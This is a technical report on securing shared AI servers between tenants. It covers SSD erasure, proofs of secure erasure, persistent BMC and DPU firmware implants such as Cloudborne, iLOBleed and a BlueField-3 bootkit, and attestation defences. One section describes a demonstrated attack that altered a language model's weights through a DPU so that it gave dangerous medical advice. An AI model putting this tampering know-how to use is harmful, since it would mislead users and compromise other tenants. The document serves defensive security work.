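*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) measured what data remained on SSDs after attempts to erase it. The researchers filled drives with recognisable patterns, tried to erase them, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly. Their chip-reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200. The drives had between 6 and 25 per cent more flash than their stated capacity. When the researchers created 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some files.

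Overwriting a whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still had about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes. Overwriting single files was much less reliable. All 13 published methods the researchers tried left data behind on at least some drives or in some runs, and in the worst case three quarters of the file remained. Overwriting only a drive's free space 100 times left at least 79 per cent of the deleted data. A powerful magnet of the kind used to erase hard disks had no effect on flash chips.

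If the cache drives of a DGX B300 had spare capacity in the same proportions, they would have between 1.8 and 7.7 TB of flash beyond the visible 30.7 TB. The low end of that range would hold most of a 2 TB model, and the high end would hold three copies. The next tenant cannot normally read this area, because the drive returns only the data its map points to. Someone who removes the drive or has altered its firmware might be able to read it.

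### Overwrite, block erase and cryptographic erase

Modern drives have built-in commands that reach the hidden cells. A device-level overwrite writes a pattern to every location that may have held data. A block erase resets the flash blocks to their empty state. Cryptographic erase works on drives that encrypt everything they store. It destroys the key, which leaves the encrypted data in place but unreadable.

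| Method | Time for a large SSD | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite by the computer | Minutes to hours, in proportion to capacity | Misses spare and remapped cells |
| Overwrite by the drive | In proportion to capacity | Depends on correct drive firmware |
| Block erase | Seconds to minutes | Depends on correct drive firmware |
| Cryptographic erase | Seconds or less | Depends on drive firmware and on the key having no other copy |

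The figures for block erase and cryptographic erase come from SNIA, a storage industry association. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023) explains that a block erase can still take longer when there are more blocks, while a cryptographic erase takes the same time whatever the size of the drive.

For 30 TB of storage and a total writing speed of 5 GB per second, one overwrite takes

30,000 GB ÷ 5 GB per second = 6,000 seconds, or 1 hour 40 minutes.

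Overwriting 30 TB spread evenly over eight drives takes 12.5 minutes if the drives all write at once, each at 5 GB per second. Reading it all back at the same speed doubles the time. Destroying the eight drives' encryption keys takes a few seconds. Overwriting is also less thorough, so an operator has little reason to choose it for an SSD with a working erase command.

A drive that supports an erase command may not carry it out correctly. Of the 12 drives that Wei and colleagues tested, eight reported that they supported a standard erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the result. Four of the other seven erased reliably. Two worked only if their firmware had recently been reset, and otherwise reported failure. The last drive reported success, but all its data was intact and a computer could still open its files.

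The results show that a success message can be false, which matters for the standards operators now follow. These drives are long out of date, however, so the results do not indicate how often current drives fail.

### What the standards ask for

IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, separates the result of an erasure from the method. A drive is cleared if nobody can read the old data through its normal connection. It is purged if nobody can recover the data by taking the drive apart and reading the chips. The third option is to destroy the drive. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization*, adds that a purge must include the drive's caches and its controller's memory, and that the drive stays unusable until the purge succeeds. If the purge fails, the owner may have to shred the drive.

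The US standards institute NIST takes a similar approach. The second revision of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), finalised that September, replaces the 2014 edition. For most techniques, it recommends that organisations follow IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or another standard they have approved. It concentrates on how to run a sanitisation programme and gives more detailed advice on cryptographic erase. IEEE (2025) has also published a companion to its standard, IEEE 2883.1, which recommends how to use the methods before reuse, resale or disposal. A private operator has to follow these documents only if a contract, a regulation or its own policy requires it.

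NIST's public draft of July 2025 advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, because the extra passes add very little protection, and recommends a purge or destruction instead. It also recommends erasing a whole drive over erasing part of it, because data may have spilled into other areas. For verification, it is enough under the draft to check that the command finished without errors and that the drive is healthy, unless the organisation also requires a search of the drive's contents.

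That check would have passed the drive that falsely reported success in 2011. The draft acknowledges that users have to trust the vendor, and reading back every drive would cancel much of the time saved by a fast erase. A cluster operator typically buys many identical drives, so it can test just one drive of each model and firmware version by filling it with markers, erasing it, taking it apart and reading the chips. This only tests a sample, but it would catch a faulty erase command before the operator relies on it across thousands of drives.

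Clearing a drive between tenants is enough if they can access it only through its normal connection and its firmware does what it reports. Purging also protects the data from anyone who handles the drive later, and it takes seconds on an encrypted SSD.

### What cryptographic erase assumes about the key

Cryptographic erase sanitises a drive by erasing its encryption key, which is a few dozen bytes, instead of terabytes of data. It works only if the drive encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it, the encryption is strong, and the key is random enough that nobody can guess it. NIST's draft rules out cryptographic erase as a purge if someone turned on encryption after the drive already held unencrypted data, or if nobody knows whether that happened.

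Destroying a drive's encryption key erases its data only if no other copy of the key survives. Many drives encrypt the data key with a second key and destroy only the second key, which works if the data key exists nowhere in readable form. Copies often survive in key backups, or when the operator's software created the key outside the drive. Software encryption is the riskiest case because the key has to be in main memory while the computer uses the drive. Halderman and colleagues recovered disk-encryption keys from main memory, and a swap file or crash dump could contain one too. An operator that relies on destroying a software key therefore has to clear main memory as well.

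The draft also asks vendors to explain which areas the drive does not encrypt and what happens when the erasure goes wrong. Its sample statement describes an invented drive that keeps its device logs after the erase. If the drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if everything else went well. An operator might reasonably want to treat such a drive as a failure.

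Wei and colleagues thought it too optimistic to assume that vendors would erase keys properly, because they had found bugs in simpler commands. Dismantling the drive can't show whether the key is gone, since encrypted data looks the same either way. They favoured a combined method called SAFE, which destroys the key and then erases every block, so that dismantling the drive can at least confirm that the blocks are empty. A block erase takes minutes at most on a current SSD, so doing both is a sensible default between tenants.

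Separate keys also help on shared storage, where the operator cannot erase the whole system because it holds other tenants' files. If each tenant has its own encryption key from the start, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the tenant's checkpoints unreadable, including old versions and backups. According to the draft, this may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage. Destroying the key does not affect unencrypted copies saved elsewhere.

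### A proof that the memory is full of something else

All these methods end with a device reporting on itself. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed a test that does not rely on the device's honesty. They designed it for small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might contain malicious software. The idea is to leave no room for the old data:

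1. A trusted computer, the verifier, generates random data equal in size to all of the device's writable memory.
2. It sends the data to the device, which has to store it over everything it held before.
3. The last part of the data serves as a secret key. The device uses it to calculate a checksum of all the rest and sends back the result.
4. The verifier, which has the same data, makes the same calculation and compares the answers.

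Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps some old data has to discard an equal amount of the new. The key arrives last, which prevents the device from calculating the checksum as the data comes in and then throwing the data away. If it has discarded *m* bits, it can try to guess them, with a chance of about

2<sup>−*m*</sup>

of being right. For 128 bits, or 16 bytes, this is about one in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The device could also guess the checksum itself, so the checksum has to be long as well.

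The argument fails if the device has outside help. It could send the random data to another machine, have that machine calculate the checksum, and keep its own memory unchanged. The verifier therefore has to cut off all the device's other communication. A strict time limit can help expose a device that fetches the data from elsewhere, but only if fetching is clearly slower than reading local memory.

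A GPU could pass an erasure test by hiding its old data elsewhere in the same AI server, such as in main memory, on a drive, in a DPU or on another GPU over NVLink. To prevent this, the operator would have to fill all of these at the same time or disconnect them from one another. The test checks only what a device holds now, so it cannot detect a copy that left the server earlier.

### Sending less data

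The original protocol has to send as much data as the device can store. For the 288 GB on one B300, the time depends heavily on the link:

| Link | Speed in bytes | Time to send 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 800-gigabit network card | 100 GB per second | 2.9 seconds |
| BMC's one-gigabit port | 0.125 GB per second | 38 minutes |

This is quick enough over the fast card to do at every change of tenant, though it still takes about 80 times longer than the minimum time for writing to HBM. The delay is a serious drawback over the management port, or when the verifier is outside the data centre. Filling all eight GPUs through the management port would take just over five hours.

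In later schemes, the verifier sends a short random number instead of the long message. The device uses this number to calculate a very long series of hashes, each of which depends on several earlier ones. The verifier then asks for results that the device can produce quickly if it has stored the series. A device that has kept too little of it must recalculate large parts, which takes much longer, so the proof depends on a time limit.

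Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published such a scheme in 2011, but the number of calculations grew with the square of the memory size. That is tolerable for a sensor with a few kilobytes. A B300 has room for nine billion 32-byte hashes, so it would need about 8.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, which would take more than 250 years at ten billion hashes per second. In 2014 Karvelas and Kiayias brought the growth much closer to linear. If it is *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*, where *n* is the number of hashes that fit in memory, the same GPU needs about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> hashes, which take 30 seconds at that speed. This is a rough lower estimate, because a real scheme may need several hashes per step and has to wait for data from distant parts of the memory.

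Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues addressed the problem of outside help in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with Relaxed Isolation Requirements* (2024). Their protocols allow the device to have an accomplice, as long as communication between the two is slow enough for the verifier to detect the accomplice from the delay. A sensor on a radio link meets this condition much more easily than a GPU, whose neighbours are a few centimetres away on high-speed links.

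Erasure is even harder to prove for drives, because the verifier has to know exactly how much memory a device has, and an SSD contains spare flash that the computer cannot address. Random data could fill every visible address while the old data stayed in the spare area, so the proof would depend on the drive's firmware, even though it was meant to work without trusting that firmware. GPU drivers also reserve some HBM, and the test program has to be stored somewhere.

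These obstacles may explain why the idea has been limited to small devices. No one appears to have published a test of a proof of secure erasure on a full AI server or a cluster. A trial on the HBM of a single node, with its other links disconnected, would be a practical first step.

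## Malicious firmware that survives a change of user

Erasing memory and drives removes a tenant's data but not the firmware on the server's other chips. A tenant who alters that firmware could keep code running on the machine after the lease ends. Researchers tested this on a commercial cloud and found their altered firmware still there when they rented the same server again.

### Why ordinary cleaning misses firmware

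Reinstalling the operating system leaves the BMC's flash chip unchanged, including the settings and user accounts stored on it. Replacing a drive removes that drive's firmware and data, but leaves the firmware on every other part in place.

A compromised BMC can also interfere with the new operating system. Administrators often reinstall a server through the BMC, which presents the installation files to the host as if they were on a USB drive. Dell's BMCs also supply small virtual drives at start-up, and Moore explains that the host runs code from these drives before any operating system loads. This is by design, but it lets whoever controls the BMC run code on a freshly cleaned host.

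Some BMCs can also read the host's memory. In 2019, researchers used an HPE BMC to read the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from the memory of a locked server. They needed no login and no software on the host.

### How a tenant reaches the BMC from inside the server

A BMC normally requires a password when someone connects over the network. It also has internal channels to the host, which the operating system can use to read temperatures or install updates. An older management standard, IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), defines several of these channels. Eclypsium explains in *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (February 2019) that they have no login, so an administrator on the host can sometimes manage the BMC without a password, and even replace its firmware.

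A bare-metal tenant has administrator rights from the start of the lease. A tenant in a virtual machine would first have to break out of it, but could then alter firmware that every other tenant on the server depends on.

The main remaining barrier is the signature check on new firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium warned that some BMCs did not check signatures and that flaws in others let attackers bypass the check. Moore still found such faults in 2026. One vendor's firmware had only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but can be recalculated by anyone who changes the file. Another vendor's BMC read the key it used to check signatures from a file that a user could replace.

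Moore also found that a settings backup could add code to a BMC without changing the firmware. The code ran at start-up, and a reset did not remove it. Comparing the firmware with an approved copy would probably miss the added code, so an operator has to restore the settings area as well.

Some hosts can bypass the update process. Two common BMC chips, ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500, have hardware links through which the host can read and write all of the BMC's memory. These links are on by default, but firmware can switch them off. The flaw, called Pantsdown, became public in January 2019, and manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years.

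The internet company Cloudflare found that some of its servers were exposed. In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly describe how the company updated the firmware and limited which programs on a host could contact the BMC. Cloudflare's logs showed no malicious activity. The limit works because Cloudflare runs the operating system on those hosts. A bare-metal tenant could remove such a limit, so a cloud operator has to close the channel between the host and the BMC somewhere the tenant cannot reopen it.

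### Cloudborne

For its Cloudborne research, Eclypsium tested whether altered BMC firmware would survive a change of customer at SoftLayer, a hosting company that had become part of IBM Cloud. SoftLayer used some Supermicro servers that Eclypsium knew from earlier research to be vulnerable.

The test required getting the same machine back, which Maurice and colleagues could not be sure of doing at Amazon in 2014. To solve this, Eclypsium chose a data centre that seemed to have only a few servers of one type, rented one of them and noted its serial numbers.

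The researchers confirmed that the BMC had the latest available firmware. They copied the firmware, changed one bit in a comment in a text file as a marker, and installed the altered copy. The change had no effect on how the BMC worked. They also created a BMC account with administrator rights. They then returned the server to IBM and rented machines under a different customer account until they got the same one again.

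| Item | What Eclypsium found on renting the server again |
|---|---|
| Extra administrator account | Gone |
| Altered BMC firmware | Still installed |
| BMC logs | Still there |
| Main BMC password | Unchanged |

IBM's procedure had reset some of the BMC's settings but not its firmware. Removing the extra account would have given little protection against a real attacker, whose firmware could create another one. A new customer could learn from the old logs what the previous one had done, and the old password could help a former customer get back in.

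The result also shows that the BMC did not properly check the signature of new firmware. Changing one bit changes the hash, so a signature check covering the whole file would have rejected the copy.

Eclypsium tested only one server and made one harmless change rather than installing a working implant (malicious code hidden in the device). It described the weakness as common to many cloud providers but reported testing only one.

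Eclypsium first contacted IBM on 6 September 2018. IBM published its response on 25 February 2019, a day before Eclypsium published the research. IBM's remedy, quoted in The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware*, was to reinstall the factory firmware on a server's BMC before giving the server to a new customer, even if the BMC reported that it was up to date. IBM would also erase the BMC's logs and create new passwords. Eclypsium's altered firmware was based on the latest version, so a procedure that replaced only old versions would have skipped it.

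IBM rated the problem low severity. According to Tech Monitor, IBM argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory made such attacks difficult. It also said that each customer's BMCs were on a separate private network and that it had found no sign of malicious use. Eclypsium rated the problem 9.3 out of 10, or critical, because a BMC has more privileges than the host, can reach the host's files and memory, and can send data out.

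Eclypsium has the better argument about the possible harm, because copying a password or switching off a security setting takes little processing power. Separate networks can stop an implant from spreading, but they do not protect the next tenant from firmware already inside the server. IBM's point about malicious use is about how likely an attack was, not how much damage it could do.

The companies also disagreed about whether the problem was fixed. Eclypsium told Tech Monitor that it still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February. Both accounts could be true, because IBM's remedy took effect only when a server passed to a new customer. The Register points out that Eclypsium sells firmware security products, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But IBM did not dispute the central finding that altered firmware could reach the next customer.

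### Attacks found in use

Criminals have used BMCs to get into servers for years. Moore lists JungleSec, a ransomware campaign from 2018, as an early example. But an attacker who uses a BMC only to get in may leave its firmware unchanged, so such cases do not show that malicious firmware persists.

iLOBleed is much stronger evidence. The security company Amnpardaz described it in 2021 as an implant in iLO 4, a BMC in HPE servers. The implant had been present since about 2020, survived reinstallation of the operating system and could wipe the host's drives on command. If an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and stayed in place.

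An operator who updates a BMC through its own software and then reads the version number from it relies on the same device for both the repair and the check. This resembles the drive that reported a successful erasure with all its files intact. Even IBM's policy of reinstalling firmware at every handover could fail against an implant like iLOBleed if the BMC installed the firmware itself. The operator needs a way to write or check the flash chip without relying on the code already there.

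On 25 June 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the BMC flaw CVE-2024-54085 to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. It lets an attacker bypass the login of MegaRAC, BMC firmware made by AMI, and has the highest possible severity score of 10. The listing is evidence that attackers used the flaw, but not that they altered any firmware.

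### What researchers found in BMC firmware

NVIDIA's security researchers had already examined AMI's BMC firmware, in work that Moore dates to 2023. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The team had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in. The firmware also lacked several standard protections against this kind of attack.

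The team then attacked the host through the BMC, using its remote keyboard and screen to change how the operating system started and get a command line without a password. Secure boot was off on that machine, but someone with control of the BMC could switch it off unless a password protected the start-up settings.

The researchers found a second route, through a function that let the BMC write directly to the chip holding the host's start-up firmware and settings. They confirmed in a test that writing to this chip could turn off secure boot. A host therefore cannot rely on secure boot to protect it from its own BMC if the BMC can write to that chip.

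NVIDIA worked with AMI, which fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers. The firmware is widely used, including in some NVIDIA systems.

Moore covered many more products in August 2026. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used language models in most stages of the work, from analysing code to drafting reports. The models processed 38 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a month. Most of the suspected flaws were not real, but 123 findings across 31 vendors were, nine of them critical and 14 of high severity. Exploiting most of these requires a valid login, but four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' software, work without one.

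Moore also scanned devices on the public internet and inside company networks, and compared the two groups. The figures below come from that comparison. Its public counts are slightly lower than those from his main scan.

| Measure | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to attack without a login through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
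| The same, including Moore's new findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Reveal a password hash before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

Moore's findings raised the count of public devices open to attack without a login nearly twelvefold. He counted exposed devices, not successful attacks or implants.

The password hashes come from a weakness in IPMI's login procedure that has been public since 2013. The BMC sends a hash calculated from the password before the person logging in has proved that they know it. An attacker can then test guesses on another computer without triggering any limit on failed logins. The standard requires this step, so the practical remedy is to turn IPMI off or use passwords that nobody can guess.

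Devices inside company networks were more exposed on all of these measures, partly because about 22 per cent of the public devices in the main scan were decoys set up to attract attackers, and Moore left them in the totals. But some internal devices were also carelessly configured. Moore found 694 HPE servers, at 84 organisations, that still used their factory passwords, and only six of them were on the public internet.

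An AI cluster should keep its BMCs on an internal network, so the company figures are the closer comparison. They are only a rough guide, because Moore did not count AI servers separately and a large AI operator may manage its BMCs better than an average company.

An attacker who gets into a BMC still has more to do to install a lasting implant. Moore divides the attack into five steps, from a connection without a login to control of the host. He found that an attacker could often combine flaws to gain administrator rights or full control of the BMC's operating system, but that changing the firmware was harder and reaching the host was harder still.

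### A bootkit on a DPU

DPUs carry a similar risk because they have their own operating systems and a direct connection to the host. NVIDIA presents its BlueField DPUs as a separate layer of security and states, in an article on their software, that attackers who take over a host cannot tamper with the security rules the DPU enforces. BlueField-4, the latest generation, is in every compute and storage system of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform.

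The DPU needs its own secure boot for this to work. NVIDIA describes a chain of checks in the BlueField software documentation. Unchangeable code in the chip checks a public key against a hash stored in the chip's fuses. Each piece of start-up software then verifies the next before running it. A flaw in any of these checks can let unapproved code run, even if the others work as designed.

In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 talk at the CanSecWest security conference, Lyakhov and Michael demonstrated a way around secure boot on BlueField-3. They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that runs during start-up, before the operating system's defences are active. They also showed that the DPU could attack the host through direct memory access (DMA).

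NVIDIA's claim is about a compromised host attacking the DPU. Lyakhov and Michael attacked the host from a compromised DPU, so their result does not disprove the claim. A bypass on BlueField-3 also does not show that BlueField-4 has the same flaw.

A bootkit in the DPU's own storage would survive a reinstallation of the host, so it could affect the next tenant. The risk to a shared server depends on who can install one. If a tenant can do so from the host, the operator has to treat every returned DPU as suspect. If installing one requires access to the management network, the main danger is a stolen administrator account or a compromised BMC. It is unclear from the talk's abstract which access is needed, and the abstract lists no affected versions or fix.

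### Changing a model's answers through a DPU

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium announced that tampering with a server's hardware could change a language model's answers. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), which accompanied a full report, names NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. CNN published the most detailed news account, Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026).

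According to the version of that account on Scripps News, the attacker generally has to be on a network with access to a DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. With access to the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory, including the model's weights. The attack takes less than a minute, and the person using the model gets no warning.

In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. CNN did not name the model or report how many weights the researchers changed. It also did not report how well the model answered other questions afterwards, which matters because a model that became worse at everything would be easier to notice.

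Model weights normally pass through main memory on their way from a drive to the GPU's own memory, where they stay during use. An attacker with access to main memory could change the weights during loading, or change the software that controls the GPU. CNN did not report which method Eclypsium used. With either method, the model file on the drive could remain correct, in which case comparing its hash with the original would not reveal the tampering.

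Changed weights in memory disappear when the operator clears the memory and loads a clean copy of the model. They threaten the next tenant only if something, such as a bootkit on the DPU, changes the weights again. Lyakhov works for Eclypsium, but CNN's account does not mention the bootkit and includes no test of whether the changed answers survived a handover.

NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory-access protection can block the attack. Eclypsium demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA platform, so it is more than hypothetical, but outside experts largely agree that the method is familiar. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, considered it fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for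 Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, called it "a pretty general attack path".

Earlier DMA attacks typically targeted passwords, encryption keys or control of the operating system. This attack instead changes the AI model, which can then mislead its users while the server otherwise works normally.

NVIDIA is also right that memory protection can stop the DPU from reaching the weights. The IOMMU can restrict the DPU to the parts of main memory it needs for network traffic, but only if the operator turns it on and sets narrow limits. Eclypsium likewise told CNN that the protection depends on how operators configure it. An attacker who controls the BMC may be able to change that configuration. NVIDIA's researchers used a BMC to turn off secure boot, and many servers control whether the IOMMU is on through the same start-up settings. The operator therefore has to secure the BMC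 too, and confirm after each restart that the IOMMU is active.

Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reported that compromising any one component could let an attacker change a model's weights. The published results support this for a DPU with access to the host's memory, but not for every chip with firmware, such as those in a power supply.

Eclypsium also has a commercial interest here, since its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that compares firmware on AI servers with a database of 15 million approved versions. The two outside reviews make the findings more credible, but neither expert reported repeating the experiment.

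### From the laboratory to an AI cluster

Researchers have demonstrated more than attackers are known to have done. The table compares their demonstrations with the real attacks that Moore lists.

| Capability | Shown by researchers | In Moore's list of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a BMC without a password | Yes | Yes, through CVE-2024-54085 |
| Keeping altered BMC firmware through a reinstallation | Yes, in Cloudborne | Yes, in iLOBleed |
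| Passing altered firmware from one cloud customer to the next | Yes, with a harmless change | No |
| Installing a bootkit on a DPU | Yes, on BlueField-3 | No |
| Changing a model's weights through a DPU | Yes, on an NVIDIA platform | No |

Moore does not identify an AI cluster as the victim of any real attack on his list. This is weak evidence that AI clusters are free of malicious firmware, because he was not searching for attacks on them. Operators may also keep incidents private, and an implant that controls a BMC can falsify the logs and version numbers that would reveal it.

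Each demonstration also covers only part of an attack. In a full attack by one tenant on the next, the attacker would start with ordinary access to an AI server, install firmware that survives the operator's cleaning, and then steal or change the next tenant's model. Cloudborne showed that altered firmware could survive a handover but did not use it to attack anyone. Eclypsium's 2026 demonstration changed a model's answers but started with access to the management side of the server, which a tenant should not have.

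## Verifying and restoring firmware

The iLOBleed implant faked firmware upgrades. To find and remove an implant that does this, an operator needs evidence from a component the attacker cannot alter, and a way to rewrite the firmware without relying on the suspect device.

### From a root of trust to a record of what loaded

A root of trust is a component that the operator has to assume works correctly, because nothing runs earlier that could check it. In a server, it is usually a small security chip, or code that the manufacturer built permanently into a larger chip. It checks the first piece of changeable firmware before that firmware runs. That piece checks the next, and so on up to the operating system.

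Secure boot stops this chain at any code without an approved signature. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, notes that the device can then follow a recovery policy, for example by loading a backup copy.

Measured boot uses the same chain to keep a record. Before one piece of software starts the next, it calculates the next one's hash and sends it to a register in the TPM, the server's security chip. Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM calculates

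new value = H(old value || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The register returns to a fixed starting value, here zero, when the server restarts.

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows the effect. Instead of applying the outer hash, it multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's hash and keeps the last three digits. The three components have the hashes 412, 275 and 638. In the last column, an attacker has changed the boot loader, so its hash is 903 instead of 275.

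| After loading | Register, original software | Register, changed boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 000 | 000 |
| Start-up firmware | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 159 | 787 |
| Operating-system kernel | 751 | 147 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final values differ. The order matters too, as loading the kernel before the boot loader would give 929.

An attacker could defeat the check in the toy version by also replacing the kernel with one whose hash is 242, which brings the register back to 751. A real hash function makes such a kernel practically impossible to find. The changed boot loader cannot remove its own entry, because the start-up firmware recorded that entry before the boot loader ran.

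The register's final value shows only that something changed, so servers also keep a log of the individual hashes. A checker can recompute the value from the log, confirm that it matches the register, and then look for the unfamiliar entry.

### Remote attestation, message by message

A compromised server could approve its own measurements, so a separate computer, the verifier, has to check them. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes this process on a BlueField DPU. The verifier connects through Redfish, a web interface for managing servers. Inside the machine, the parts exchange certificates and signed measurements using a standard protocol called SPDM (Security Protocols and Data Models).

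1. The verifier logs in to the DPU's BMC and asks which parts can attest. There are two: a root of trust for the DPU's processors and network firmware, and another for the BMC's firmware.
2. The verifier fetches the certificate chain of one of them. The last certificate contains the device's public key, and each certificate in the chain vouches for the next, starting from NVIDIA's own.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number of 32 bytes, called a nonce, and lists the measurements it wants.
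4. The root of trust signs the measurements and the nonce together with its private key. The BMC then makes the result available for collection.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. A report saved before the firmware changed would contain a different number.
6. The verifier compares each measurement with its reference value, the value that approved firmware should produce.
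7. If everything matches, the operator admits the device. If not, the operator keeps it out of service and investigates.

The nonce prevents the reuse of old reports only if the verifier chooses it. On some NVIDIA switch systems, one of the interfaces makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the verifier sends none. A compromised BMC could then return an old report with its old nonce, and the verifier could not detect this.

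### Extending the checks beyond the host

A TPM normally covers only the host's start-up. SPDM extends attestation to other devices, each with its own root of trust. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how this works for the switch unit that links the GPUs in a GB200 rack.

| What the verifier can check | What signs the measurement |
|---|---|
| BMC firmware | A root of trust outside the BMC |
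| Configuration of a reprogrammable logic chip (FPGA) | A root of trust outside the chip |
| The CPU's start-up firmware | A root of trust outside the CPU |
| Firmware of the NVSwitch chips | A root of trust outside each chip |
| Operating-system boot loaders and some start-up settings | The TPM |

The BMC collects the first four kinds of measurement and passes them on, so the verifier never contacts those roots of trust directly. A compromised BMC can withhold a report but cannot forge one, because only the roots of trust can access the private keys.

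Each of these components keeps two copies of its firmware in flash, and its root of trust measures both. If it measured only the copy in use, an attacker could alter the spare and wait for the component to switch to it.

A GPU's report instead goes through the driver on the host. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes software that collects the GPU's evidence and a cloud service that makes the final check. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes an accelerator card that uses the same protocol as NVIDIA, SPDM, and the same file format for reference values.

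### Who issues the reference values

NVIDIA certifies the identities of its network devices and supplies the reference values for checking them, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. For GPUs, NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds the driver and firmware, then signs the values and puts them on a public server. Operators can write their own verifier, but a match still means only that the device reports firmware that NVIDIA approved.

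The comparison covers more than the main firmware. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists what one of its network cards reports, including hashes of the main firmware, the security controller's firmware and several groups of settings. The card also reports whether anyone has activated special debugging permissions. The reference value for this entry is all zeros, so a card with these permissions active fails the comparison even if its firmware is unchanged.

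A tenant who does not trust the operator can run the verifier instead. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a prototype that allows this. Bolted keeps a server in an isolated "airlock" until the server passes attestation. The start-up firmware is open source and builds to exactly the same file every time, so tenants can read the code, build it and calculate the reference value themselves.

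Allocating and preparing a server took about three minutes, and attestation added roughly 25 per cent, or less than a minute. In 2019 there was no standard way for GPUs and network cards to attest to an outsider. SPDM now provides one, but when a manufacturer supplies only compiled firmware, tenants cannot build it from source and still depend on the manufacturer's reference values.

### Restoring firmware from outside

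NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) sets out three aims: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that occur, and recover quickly and securely. The firmware maker AMI explains the grades based on these aims. A platform is "protected" if its critical devices resist changes, "recoverable" if they can detect and repair corruption, and "resilient" if they do all three. In Cloudborne, IBM's servers failed the first two aims because the BMC accepted altered firmware and nobody noticed the change at the handover.

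Recovery should not depend on the suspect code. A separate root of trust with access to the flash chip can overwrite the firmware while the BMC is stopped, or a technician can connect a programming device directly to the chip. The operator also has to restore the BMC's settings area, which can hold added code. The device then needs a full restart and a new attestation.

Checking the signature does not stop an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw and exploiting it, because the old version's signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this with a security version number, which the manufacturer raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The device stores the lowest number it accepts. If the minimum is 5, it refuses firmware numbered 4. However, the operator can no longer return to the old version if the new one causes faults.

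The latest measurement format for the ConnectX-8 includes this minimum, but NVIDIA's reference file leaves it out. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, which covers switch systems, tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value. An operator who applied the same rule to network cards would not notice a card that still accepted old firmware. It is worth setting a minimum for each model and checking it separately.

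An unsigned version number from a suspect device does not prove which firmware is running, because malicious firmware can report the same number. Putting the number in a signed report helps only if a component the attacker does not control measured the firmware. A hash is stronger evidence because it depends on the whole file, so it would have exposed Eclypsium's one-bit change in the Cloudborne test.

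### Caliptra

Chip makers have mostly designed their own roots of trust, which outsiders cannot easily inspect. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 as a shared, open-source alternative. It is a design for a small block of circuits that a manufacturer can include in a CPU, GPU, drive or other data-centre chip. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) puts the full version at about 1.64 million logic gates, most of them for cryptography and protecting keys.

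The first version of Caliptra, from 2024, gave a chip an identity and let it attest to its firmware. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project, says in its presentation *Caliptra* (2025) that version 2.0 added the manufacturer's secure boot and "streaming boot". With streaming boot, a chip receives its firmware over an internal link when it starts, so it need not rely on a copy in its own flash. This leaves an attacker one fewer place to put altered firmware, though the source of the incoming file also needs protection.

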